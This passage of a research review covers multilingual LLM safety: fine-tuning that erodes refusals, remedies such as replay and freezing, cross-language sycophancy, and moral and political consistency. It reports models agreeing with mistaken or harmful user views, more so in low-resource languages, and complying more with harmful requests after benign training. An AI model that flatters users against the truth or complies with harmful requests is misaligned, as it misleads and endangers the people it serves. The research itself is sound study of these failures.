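The most detailed test of later training is *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* by Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026). They generated 1,000 English prompts and answers, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then fine-tuned copies of six small Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models, each copy on one language, with three runs per language. The study covers 357 models, including those from longer training and other variations.

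Each copy was tested on 440 harmful requests in English and on the same requests in its own training language, so a copy trained on Hindi was not tested in Portuguese. Native speakers checked the translated requests. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the three smallest models complied with, for the three training languages with published figures.

| Model | Training language | English requests, before | English requests, after | Same-language requests, before | Same-language requests, after |
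|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | English | 30.2% | 65.5% | 30.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemma-3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | English | 34.5% | 38.4% | 34.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% | 69.8% | 83.2% | 69.8% |
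| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

The English-trained copies serve as a control because they received the same material with no change of language. In Gemma-3 1B, English training raised compliance with English requests by 35 percentage points, and Hindi training raised it by 47. About three-quarters of the damage seen with Hindi training therefore also occurred with English training. In Llama-3.2 1B, the increases were 4 and 16 points, so most of the damage there came from the change of language.

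The larger models changed less and in different ways. Gemma-3 4B responded to harmful English requests almost as before after English training. After training in another language, it usually complied with fewer harmful English requests, but its compliance in that language rose sharply. The copy trained on Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as the original model, the largest proportional rise that Hawkins and colleagues highlight. Llama-3.2 3B became more compliant in English whatever the training language, but its compliance in the training language rose for only about half of the languages.

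Ratios exaggerate some of these changes because the models usually complied less often outside English to begin with. After English training, Gemma-3 1B's compliance more than tripled in Portuguese and roughly doubled in English, but the increases were closer in absolute terms, at 43 and 35 percentage points. The Irish results are also hard to interpret because reviewers found 17% of a sample of the Irish training translations inaccurate, compared with 2% or less in every other language.

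A gentler training setting still made Gemma-3 1B more compliant, though by less. In a small check on bigger models, Llama 3.1 8B complied with more harmful English requests after training in either English or Hindi, and the increase was larger after English. Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters became less compliant. These results don't show that training in a foreign language is generally worse for safety than training in English.

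### Why ability scores missed the change

Hawkins and colleagues used a short version of the MMLU test to check whether models damaged by fine-tuning scored worse on general knowledge. A model can stop refusing harmful requests and still keep its MMLU score, because the test's questions are ones it should answer.

The relationship between knowledge and compliance varied from model to model. Copies of Gemma-3 1B with better knowledge scores tended to comply with more harmful requests, while Llama-3.2 1B's compliance rose as its knowledge scores fell. The models also predicted ordinary English text better after fine-tuning, so a developer who checked only that measure would have missed that Gemma-3 1B's compliance with harmful requests had doubled.

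Qwen3 0.6B was an exception. It complied with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning, but it also answered fewer harmless ones, which suggests a general decline. The drop in its harmful compliance rate in Hindi, from 42.3% to 4.8%, is therefore poor evidence of better safety.

To look for a cause inside the models, the team used 44 harmless and 44 harmful English prompts to compute a vector similar to the refusal direction, then measured how far fine-tuning had moved it. English training moved the vector most in five of the six models, yet the English-trained copies often stayed closest to the original compliance rate.

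A small change can matter more than a large one if it goes in a more damaging direction. Suppose a model refuses while it is east of a boundary that runs from north to south. Moving ten steps north leaves its behaviour unchanged, but moving two steps west may take it across the boundary. The formula for forgetting allows for this because it sets only an upper limit, and a large change in a flat direction does little harm.

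The smallest displacements went with the largest rises in compliance in both Llama models, but with extra refusals in Gemma-3 4B and Qwen3 4B. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that non-English training leaves a model uncertain about some English requests, and that each model then falls back on its own default of complying or refusing. This is plausible but untested, as they didn't alter the representations to see whether behaviour changed. They also compared only nine training languages per model, and calculated distances from a two-dimensional summary that kept 65% to 78% of the variation.

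### Teaching an aligned model a language from raw text

When a language has few written instructions to train on, developers often have only raw text. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) trained separate copies of aligned OLMo 2 models, each on 200 million tokens of Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa or Igbo. They compared ordinary training, which changes every parameter, with a method that freezes half the columns in each table of parameters.

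To choose the columns, they ran 500 of the model's original instruction examples through it and scored each parameter by multiplying its size by the strength of the signals reaching it. They then froze the columns with the highest total scores. In a control version, they froze the same number of randomly chosen columns. The table shows averages over the five languages, and higher is better for every score.

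| Model and training | English safety | Following English instructions | Translation into the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 85.1 | 67.5 | 20.1 |
| 7B, all parameters trained | 79.7 | 45.6 | 30.7 |
| 7B, random half frozen | 83.5 | 60.8 | 30.2 |
| 7B, important half frozen | 85.0 | 66.9 | 31.0 |
| 13B, original | 82.1 | 76.3 | 22.4 |
| 13B, all parameters trained | 73.7 | 44.8 | 33.6 |
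| 13B, random half frozen | 78.3 | 63.0 | 33.6 |
| 13B, important half frozen | 80.5 | 73.0 | 34.1 |

Ordinary training reduced English safety by 5.4 points in the smaller model and 8.4 in the larger one. It harmed instruction following more, so safety was one of several things the models lost from alignment training.

Freezing the important half of the columns prevented nearly all of the safety loss in the 7B model and most of it in the 13B model, and translation into Igbo improved as much as it did without freezing. If the models had lost English safety because they lacked the capacity for Igbo, freezing those columns should have made Igbo harder to learn. A lack of capacity should also cause less damage in a larger model, but the 13B model lost more safety than the 7B model. Two models from one family are too few to establish a trend, but both results suggest overwriting rather than a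 lack of capacity.

An earlier experiment found more damage in the new language than in English. For *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li and Lee (2024) trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on one billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. Its rate of toxic output on Chinese prompts rose from 0.22% to 5.74%, while the English rate rose only from 0.03% to 0.05%. Knowledge scores stayed about the same.

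The original model's safety training may never have carried over to Chinese, which could explain part of that increase. The gap would have been hard to see before the extra training, when the model answered 99% of ordinary Chinese prompts in English. Afterwards it answered 83.5% of them in Chinese, and the versions that wrote more Chinese were generally more toxic. However, the model's English score did fall on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. It dropped from 44.6 to 40.2, close to the 39.0 the model scored before alignment.

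Adapting a model with raw text can also make it safer in the new language. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) adapted Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to seven languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Tamil. The method added new tokens to the vocabulary and trained only the parameters that handle tokens and the first two and last two layers. The result was then merged with the original model, and the original parameters were restored for the markers between conversational turns. The adapted models consistently beat the originals on translated tests of truthfulness, toxicity and implicit hate speech. Leaving the middle layers alone may have helped, since Shin and Hwang found that safety training changes those layers most, at least for Korean. The safety tests covered only the new languages, so they don't measure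 whether the models stayed safe in English.

### Confused answers that count as safe

Later training can also make a model incoherent, which makes it harder to measure what the model has forgotten. *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a Cohere Labs paper by a volunteer team, studied Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, using harmful requests that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian in one sentence. Many multilingual people mix languages this way every day. Unlike the other studies here, this one fine-tuned the model on harmful data, so it doesn't show the effects of harmless training.

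Like Shen and colleagues, the team kept a separate category for answers that neither refused nor helped. These answers were in the wrong language, treated the request as a translation exercise, or made no sense. Before fine-tuning, about 30% of answers were confused in this way. A test that sorted answers only into safe and unsafe would have rated the model 96% safe, but the model refused 66% of the requests. In copies fine-tuned on English data, 44% to 45% of answers were confused.

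These figures show how a safety score could stay high while refusals fell. If a model went from 66% refusals and 30% confused answers to 51% and 45%, a two-way test would score it 96% safe both times. The project is still in progress and covers one model, and its results depended heavily on the training settings. Hawkins and colleagues may have miscounted in the same way, since they also used a two-way measure and noticed that a small proportion of answers to English requests came back in the training language.

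### Mixing safety examples back in

The standard remedy for forgetting is replay, which repeats some of the earlier training data during or after the new training. Ung and colleagues trained their model on safety, then ability, then safety again. Using 5% of the safety data in the last stage restored safety accuracy almost to its original level, with little loss of ability.

The results are less even across languages. Shin and Hwang trained copies of the models on ordinary instructions mixed with English safety examples. The safety examples made up under 3% of the mixture and were new rather than taken from the models' original data. The table gives the copies' unsafe-answer rates in the language of the instructions.

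| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama, instructions only | Llama, with safety examples | Qwen3 8B, before | Qwen3, instructions only | Qwen3, with safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 37.8% | 57.9% | 37.1% | 10.7% | 44.6% | 11.4% |
| Bengali | 42.8% | 50.0% | 32.7% | 32.0% | 36.8% | 34.0% |
| Swahili | 55.9% | 58.5% | 42.6% | 72.9% | 73.4% | 73.0% |
| Telugu | 47.4% | 49.3% | 42.2% | 50.0% | 52.8% | 52.1% |

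Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions raised the rate of unsafe answers in all eight cases. The rise was largest for Qwen3 in Korean, where the rate quadrupled while reading and general knowledge scores changed by half a point or less. A second judge, which agreed with human annotators on all 50 Korean answers they checked, found a similar rise, from 11.0% to 40.1%. Adding the English safety examples removed almost all of the rise. Qwen3 was already largely unsafe in Swahili before this fine-tuning.

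The choice of safety examples matters as well as the number. *DataRx* (2026) reports that mixing randomly chosen safety data into task-specific fine-tuning gave highly inconsistent results. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) likewise argues for selecting the most effective examples, because good safety data is expensive to collect and larger sets cost more to train on. Merging an adapted model with its original is another partial remedy. *BYOL* (2026), a study of adaptation to low-resource languages, reports that merging helped preserve English-aligned behaviour on bias and toxicity, but warns that merging alone probably can't guarantee safety in several languages.

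Developers can also teach a model the new language before aligning it. *Chat Vector* (2023) describes a way to do this with little compute when both the unaligned and the aligned versions of a model are available. The developer trains the unaligned version on text in the new language, subtracts the original unaligned parameters from the aligned ones, and adds the difference to the newly trained model. In one set-up, adding the full difference produced answers in the intended language for only 20.9% of safety prompts, compared with 99.9% when adding half of it.

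### How forgetting differs from dilution in joint training

In joint training, languages share parameters throughout, and safety examples can correct any change that weakens refusal. This is how models trained for safety in 44 languages at once could still become safer in English. In sequential training, that correction stops once the safety data is no longer included. The same pattern appears in pretraining, where early languages recovered after new ones were added only because text in the early languages stayed in the mixture.

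The number of languages explains little of this damage. Hawkins and colleagues tested six models whose developers already listed the nine languages as supported, so the fine-tuning added no new ones. Fine-tuning on English data alone doubled Gemma-3 1B's compliance with harmful requests. Each adapted OLMo model gained only one language, yet ordinary training still lowered English safety on average at both model sizes.

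A small model that learns thirty languages one after another might both forget its refusals and run short of capacity. To separate the two causes, researchers could train copies of one aligned model on the same new-language text and safety examples, mixed together for some copies and in sequence for others. They could repeat this with one, five and twenty added languages. Damage that appeared only in the sequential copies would be forgetting, while damage that grew with the number of languages in the mixed copies, even though no language's data was reduced, would be dilution. No published study appears to have run this comparison.

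## Do a model's values stay the same from one language to the next?

A model that refuses to explain bomb-making in every language can still side with a user in one language and criticise the same user in another. Refusal is therefore a narrow test of values. Researchers have also compared, across languages, how readily models agree with mistaken users, how they judge moral dilemmas, how they answer political questionnaires and how they treat particular groups.

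### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's opinion even when that opinion is wrong or harmful. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models of 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages. Each language had 4,950 test items covering 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities, for a total of about 1.1 million tests across all models and languages.

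The models didn't write answers. For each prompt the team supplied two fixed replies, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or declined, and calculated which the model found more probable:

score of a reply = sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens ÷ number of tokens.

If the agreeing reply scores −1.1 and the other −1.4, the result counts as sycophantic. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps a reply from losing just because it is long. The table shows the share of sycophantic results in 19 high-resource languages, 14 low-resource languages such as Tamil and Urdu, and five languages almost absent from instruction training, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

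| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Every model was most sycophantic in the last group. Sycophancy rose about as much on dangerous topics as on harmless ones, so safety training gave no extra protection on the dangerous ones. Gemma and Sarvam-M, which is tuned for Indian languages, did about as well in the low-resource group as in the high-resource one.

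These rates are better read as a failure of values to transfer than as a readiness to flatter. A model that couldn't understand Khmer would favour neither reply and score around 50%, which is close to several of the figures in the last column. Some models exceeded 70% on dangerous topics in Khmer and Lao, but that may be because agreement is easier to predict than refusal in a language they handle poorly.

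Shah and colleagues blame vocabularies that split words in these languages into many tokens, and describe their evidence as causal. But the evidence consists of correlations and comparisons between models that also differ in other ways. Languages whose words are split into many tokens also usually have little training text.

The high-resource column is more relevant to dilution. Aya Expanse, which Cohere designed to be multilingual, has the highest rate there, as we would expect if adding languages caused dilution. But Sarvam-M, which also received extra training in several languages, has the lowest. Sarvam-M is also the largest of the six models, and all six had different alignment training, so the column doesn't show whether adding languages causes dilution.

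### The same dilemma in English and Chinese

Unlike refusal tests, moral dilemmas test a model's judgement on questions that a reasonable person could answer either way. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) had models decide whether the narrator had acted wrongly in 847 personal conflicts from Reddit and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. In one case, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

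A difference like this could come from the language of the story or the language of the model's reasoning. The team therefore tested nine models on all four combinations, including English stories with Chinese reasoning and the reverse. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the story's language moved the share of "acted wrongly" verdicts by an average of 3.5 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for changing the reasoning language. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same, at 3.3 and 6.9.

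When only the reasoning language changes, the model reads exactly the same story, so a bad translation can't cause the shift. The team also repeated the experiment using Google Translate instead of language models to translate the stories, and the reasoning language again mattered about twice as much as the story's language. The design accounts less well for random variation. Each model answered once, on a setting that always picks the most likely token, so the results don't show how many verdicts would change if someone merely reworded the English story. Some Chinese models also kept reasoning in Chinese when told to use English, although the pattern held among models that mostly complied.

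The averages understate how often individual verdicts changed, because opposite changes cancel out. The models changed between 16% and 37% of their verdicts, each measured on the set of dilemmas where it was less consistent.

To find out whether the models' priorities had changed, Li and colleagues fitted an equation to each model's verdicts:

log-odds of "acted wrongly" = baseline + sum of (weight × prominence) over moral concerns such as care, loyalty and equality.

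A change in the baseline makes a model harsher or more lenient about everything. If the baseline falls from −0.4 to −0.9, for example, the chance of a guilty verdict in a story with no prominent concerns falls from 40% to 29%. A change in the weights would alter how much each concern affects the verdict. The ranking of the weights stayed similar across languages, with an average correlation of 0.88, while the baseline moved. Most models were more lenient in Chinese. The paper calls this "calibration drift, not value drift". It resembles the earlier finding that some models are more likely to answer requests of all kinds outside English, but no worse at recognising harmful ones.

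The conclusion is plausible but not firmly established. The ranking covers only seven concerns, and a high average can hide a reversal in particular dilemmas. The Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as the English, and shorter reasoning was associated with more lenient verdicts, so the difference in verdicts may partly reflect less deliberation.

There is some separate evidence that the language a model reasons in matters. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, changed only the language of reasoning and kept the question and final answer in English. Averaged over 14 other languages, the share of distinct answers to open-ended questions rose by 5 to 8 percentage points in four models. Combined answers from reasoning in different languages also covered a wider range of cultural values than repeated samples in English.

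### Dilemmas judged by native speakers

Translated dilemmas may favour the language in which people first wrote and judged them. To address this, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open models on several collections originally in English, one originally in Chinese, and one with separate judgements from speakers of each of six languages. They measured agreement with the human judgements using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1.

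On the last collection, the models averaged 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Translation can't explain that gap. Chinese had no advantage on the Chinese collection either, where Russian scored highest, at 0.51. But agreement with native speakers depends on ability as well as values, so a model that reads Hindi badly will often disagree with Hindi speakers whatever its priorities are.

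The reasons the models gave varied less than their verdicts. In one Qwen model's answers, arguments from consequences were most common in every language except Hindi, where arguments from duty were most common. Another model classified the arguments, and a human expert checked only 40 of its classifications, in English and Hindi.

### Political questionnaires

Surveys make it easier to separate the effects of language and wording, because researchers can ask the same question many times and in several versions. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular test of political views, in English, Spanish and French. They submitted each statement separately and ran the whole test four times in each language. They then repeated the test with new machine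 translations, and again after rewording all three versions by translating them into German and back.

The table shows how far each model moved on the economic scale, which runs from −10 (left) to 10 (right), when the language changed from English to French.

| Model | Official versions | New French translation | All versions reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +4.8 | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| GPT-4o | −0.9 | −1.9 | −2.0 |
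| GPT-5.2 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −3.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Mistral Large | −1.3 | −1.8 | −1.5 |

The new translation reproduced the broad pattern, so errors in the official French version can't fully explain it. Chance can't fully explain the larger shifts either, since the most robust ones, across both scales and all pairs of languages, were more than twice their standard deviation over the four runs.

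However, the scores also depend heavily on wording. Rewording the English statements moved four of the five models between 0.9 and 2.5 points to the right. These shifts are as large as most of the French ones, and they probably explain part of the last column, since French looks further left when the English baseline moves right. GPT-3.5's shift of +2.1 in Spanish disappeared after rewording. A different political test also found differences between languages, but not always in the same models or the same direction. Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat their results as a warning about measurement rather than proof that a model holds different beliefs in French. All five models stayed on the economic left in all three languages.

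Other studies have found more stability. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and found few significant differences between languages. It first excluded nine of 15 models for unreliable answers, which may also have removed the models most sensitive to language. Training models towards particular political views with only English examples then shifted their answers almost equally in all five languages, so values taught in English can carry over to related, well-covered languages, much as refusal does. An earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), also found fairly consistent values across English, Chinese, German and Japanese.

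Small changes in procedure could account for some of the disagreement. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) found that a model's apparent similarity to human respondents depends on whether it reasons before answering and on how the researcher samples its answers. He recommends sampling dozens of answers per question. Official survey translations don't guarantee a fair comparison either. For *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), translators checked an international survey and found 20 discrepancies in the version used in China, including 18 missing questions.

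### How models treat groups

There is less evidence on how models treat different groups of people. For *CIVICS*, Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues wrote test statements by hand in several languages on subjects such as immigration, disability rights and the rights of sexual minorities. Much of the other evidence concerns classifiers, small models that label text and are often used to decide which posts a website removes.

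Sentiment classifiers can reverse their rating of a sentence when it is translated from Bengali to English. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* tested four classifiers on 7,350 Bengali sentences and their English translations, and counted how often each rated one version positive and the other negative. The rate ranged from 3.6% for a large model to 28.7% for a compressed one. Capacity may contribute, but another compressed model reversed only 8.6% of its ratings, while a model specialised in Indian languages reversed 20.0%. The paper also cites an audit in which Bengali sentiment tools treated text differently according to the gender, religion or nationality it mentioned.

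Unequal treatment can occur within one language too. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports tests of 20 safety classifiers on English dialects. Average accuracy was 82.8% in standard American English and 67.1% across 50 other dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect examples cut the overall gap to 0.2 percentage points or less, but the classifiers still missed harmful text about six points more often in six of the dialects. Lucas and colleagues conclude that later training can't fully make up for what pretraining lacks, though their result also shows that it can make up for most of it.

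### More languages, or each language's own norms?

None of these studies varied the number of training languages, and no published experiment appears to have measured how that number affects moral judgements, survey answers or sycophancy. The evidence therefore can't show whether crowding makes a model's values less stable.

The main alternative is that each language's text brings its own norms. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (2026) contrasts two possibilities, that a multilingual model is like one person who speaks many languages, or that it is like many single-language models with different values inside one system. If French text carried French norms into a model, we would expect different models' values to shift in the same direction in French, toward the views of French speakers.

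The evidence for either is weak. GPT-3.5 moved to the right in French, while Mistral Large moved to the left. On the Chinese dilemmas, the models already found fault in only about 30% of cases, compared with 50% in the human labels, and most became even more lenient in Chinese, which took them further from the Chinese judgements. Farid and colleagues also compared models' choices with the moral values of the people who judged the dilemmas and found no significant link in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. Imported norms might still exist, because alignment training could mask or distort what a model learned from the original text.

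Farid and colleagues looked for a more direct connection by searching OLMo 2's public training data for phrases from the model's moral reasoning. Of the web documents that matched Chinese answers, 89% were in Chinese, and of those that matched Spanish answers, 85% were in Spanish. This is nearly automatic, since a Chinese phrase can hardly match a document with no Chinese in it. It is more informative that the documents for Chinese, Hindi and Russian answers came mostly from the corresponding cultural region. But only about 3% of the words in English answers matched the training text exactly, and the shares in other languages were similarly low. The authors also say that a match doesn't show that a document caused a judgement.

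A better test would be to train one copy of a model on text by French writers and another on the same amount of English text translated into French, then align both in the same way. If models learn norms from the text they train on, the first copy's answers to moral questions should be closer to those of French people. The dilution experiment outlined earlier could also check whether a model's moral judgements in English become less consistent when someone rewords the question.

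### Should the answers be the same?

Even a perfect measurement of a model's values in each language would not show which differences are faults. The case for consistency is strongest for protection from serious harm, because instructions for making a weapon are as dangerous in Hausa as in English. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also argue that accountability requires consistency, because French speakers see only the French answers and can't object to a difference they don't know about.

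*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) reports a survey of 348 people. Among the 44 who left a relevant comment, the most common view was that medical content should stay the same across languages, but that a model may adapt how it communicates that content to the reader. This group is small and self-selected, and its view may not extend to moral questions, which have less settled answers than medical ones.

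Lucas and colleagues object to developers writing their definitions of harm for English speakers and applying them everywhere. They argue that speakers of low-resource languages suffer a "dual curse", in which models give them harmful answers more often and useful answers less often. English-based rules can contribute to both, since a filter may miss a caste-based slur yet treat an ordinary question about Muslim religious practice as extremism. Their review, like earlier ones, found that most safety research was on English (189 of 207 studies).

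One objection is that any universal standard imposes one culture's values on others. The paper proposes a compromise in which everyone gets the same minimum protection against harms such as child sexual abuse material and weapons instructions, and affected communities define the rest. Developers would report both successful attacks and refusals of legitimate requests for every language.

The two sides are therefore closer than they appear, and the hard question is who speaks for a community. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that at least 22 countries require automated moderation to remove speech that governments dislike. A government could present its censorship as a local definition of harm, and a majority could decline to protect a minority. The paper proposes consultation and continuing consent, but these don't settle what happens when members of one community disagree. Language is also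 a poor guide to community, since Spanish speakers in Madrid and Lima may want different rules.

The paper's technical claims are weaker than its moral argument. It opens by describing GPT-5's behaviour in Javanese but cites Shen and colleagues' 2024 study, which tested GPT-4. It also says that alignment after pretraining is structurally ineffective in low-resource languages, which is hard to reconcile with the later success of safety training in 44 languages. It recommends a method that cut harmful answers by 78% to 89% and describes it as a change to pretraining. The original study applied the method to Cohere's Aya model after pretraining, by training it on synthetic refusals, so the result is better evidence for alignment training than for changing pretraining. The paper does acknowledge that its main figures need independent replication.

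### Training on global and local harms

The division between universal and local harm comes from an earlier experiment. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write 7,419 harmful prompts and label each one as global (universal) or local. A global harm is one people recognise anywhere, such as a request for a suicide method. Recognising a local harm takes cultural or historical knowledge. In one Filipino prompt, for example, the writer asked why the Badjao, an indigenous group left out of the education system, shouldn't be educated. About a third of the prompts were local.

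The team used a sample of these prompts to generate 5,457 safety examples in six of the languages and mixed them with about 30,000 general ones. They trained an early version of Aya 23 8B on the preferred answers and then applied DPO. On one set of prompts translated into all six languages, harmful answers fell by 54.7%, and GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to ordinary requests 71% of the time. On the original prompts, global harms fell by 64.2% and local ones by 59.7%. The reduction was largest in Arabic, at 79.0%, and smallest in French, at 32.1%. Local harms in French increased, which the team couldn't explain.

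They also trained versions on only one kind of harm. The table shows the share of harmful answers after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone and after SFT followed by DPO. The original model's rates were about 26% for local harms and 36% for global ones.

| Safety examples | Local harms, SFT | Local harms, with DPO | Global harms, SFT | Global harms, with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global only | 11.4% | 10.7% | 12.7% | 12.2% |
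| Local only | 10.9% | 7.6% | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.5% | 10.6% | 12.6% | 12.9% |

Training on local harms alone worked best against global harms, better even than training on global harms. If that holds generally, developers can use local definitions of harm without giving up universal protection. Oddly, adding global examples to local ones made the DPO model worse, and the authors have no firm explanation.

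GPT-4 judged these answers, and human annotators were much stricter. On a sample, they rated 30.5% of the final model's answers harmful, while GPT-4 rated 14.4% harmful. The annotators' figure before training was 56.7%, so they also saw a large improvement. The study reports no over-refusal rate, so some of the gain may have come from the model refusing more harmless requests.

Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that a model can improve in each language without getting worse in another. Their model became safer in all six languages, but neither this study nor the 44-language experiment had an English-only version for comparison.

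The team later studied merging a safety-trained model with a more capable one, and Lucas and colleagues cite Cohere's Command A as a commercial use of the approach. Newer tests, such as those by Azime and colleagues and by Neuwinger and colleagues, also cover local harms more thoroughly. The newer Apertus model has trouble with local names in Hausa, which shows that a model can handle harms translated from English fairly well and still fail on local ones.
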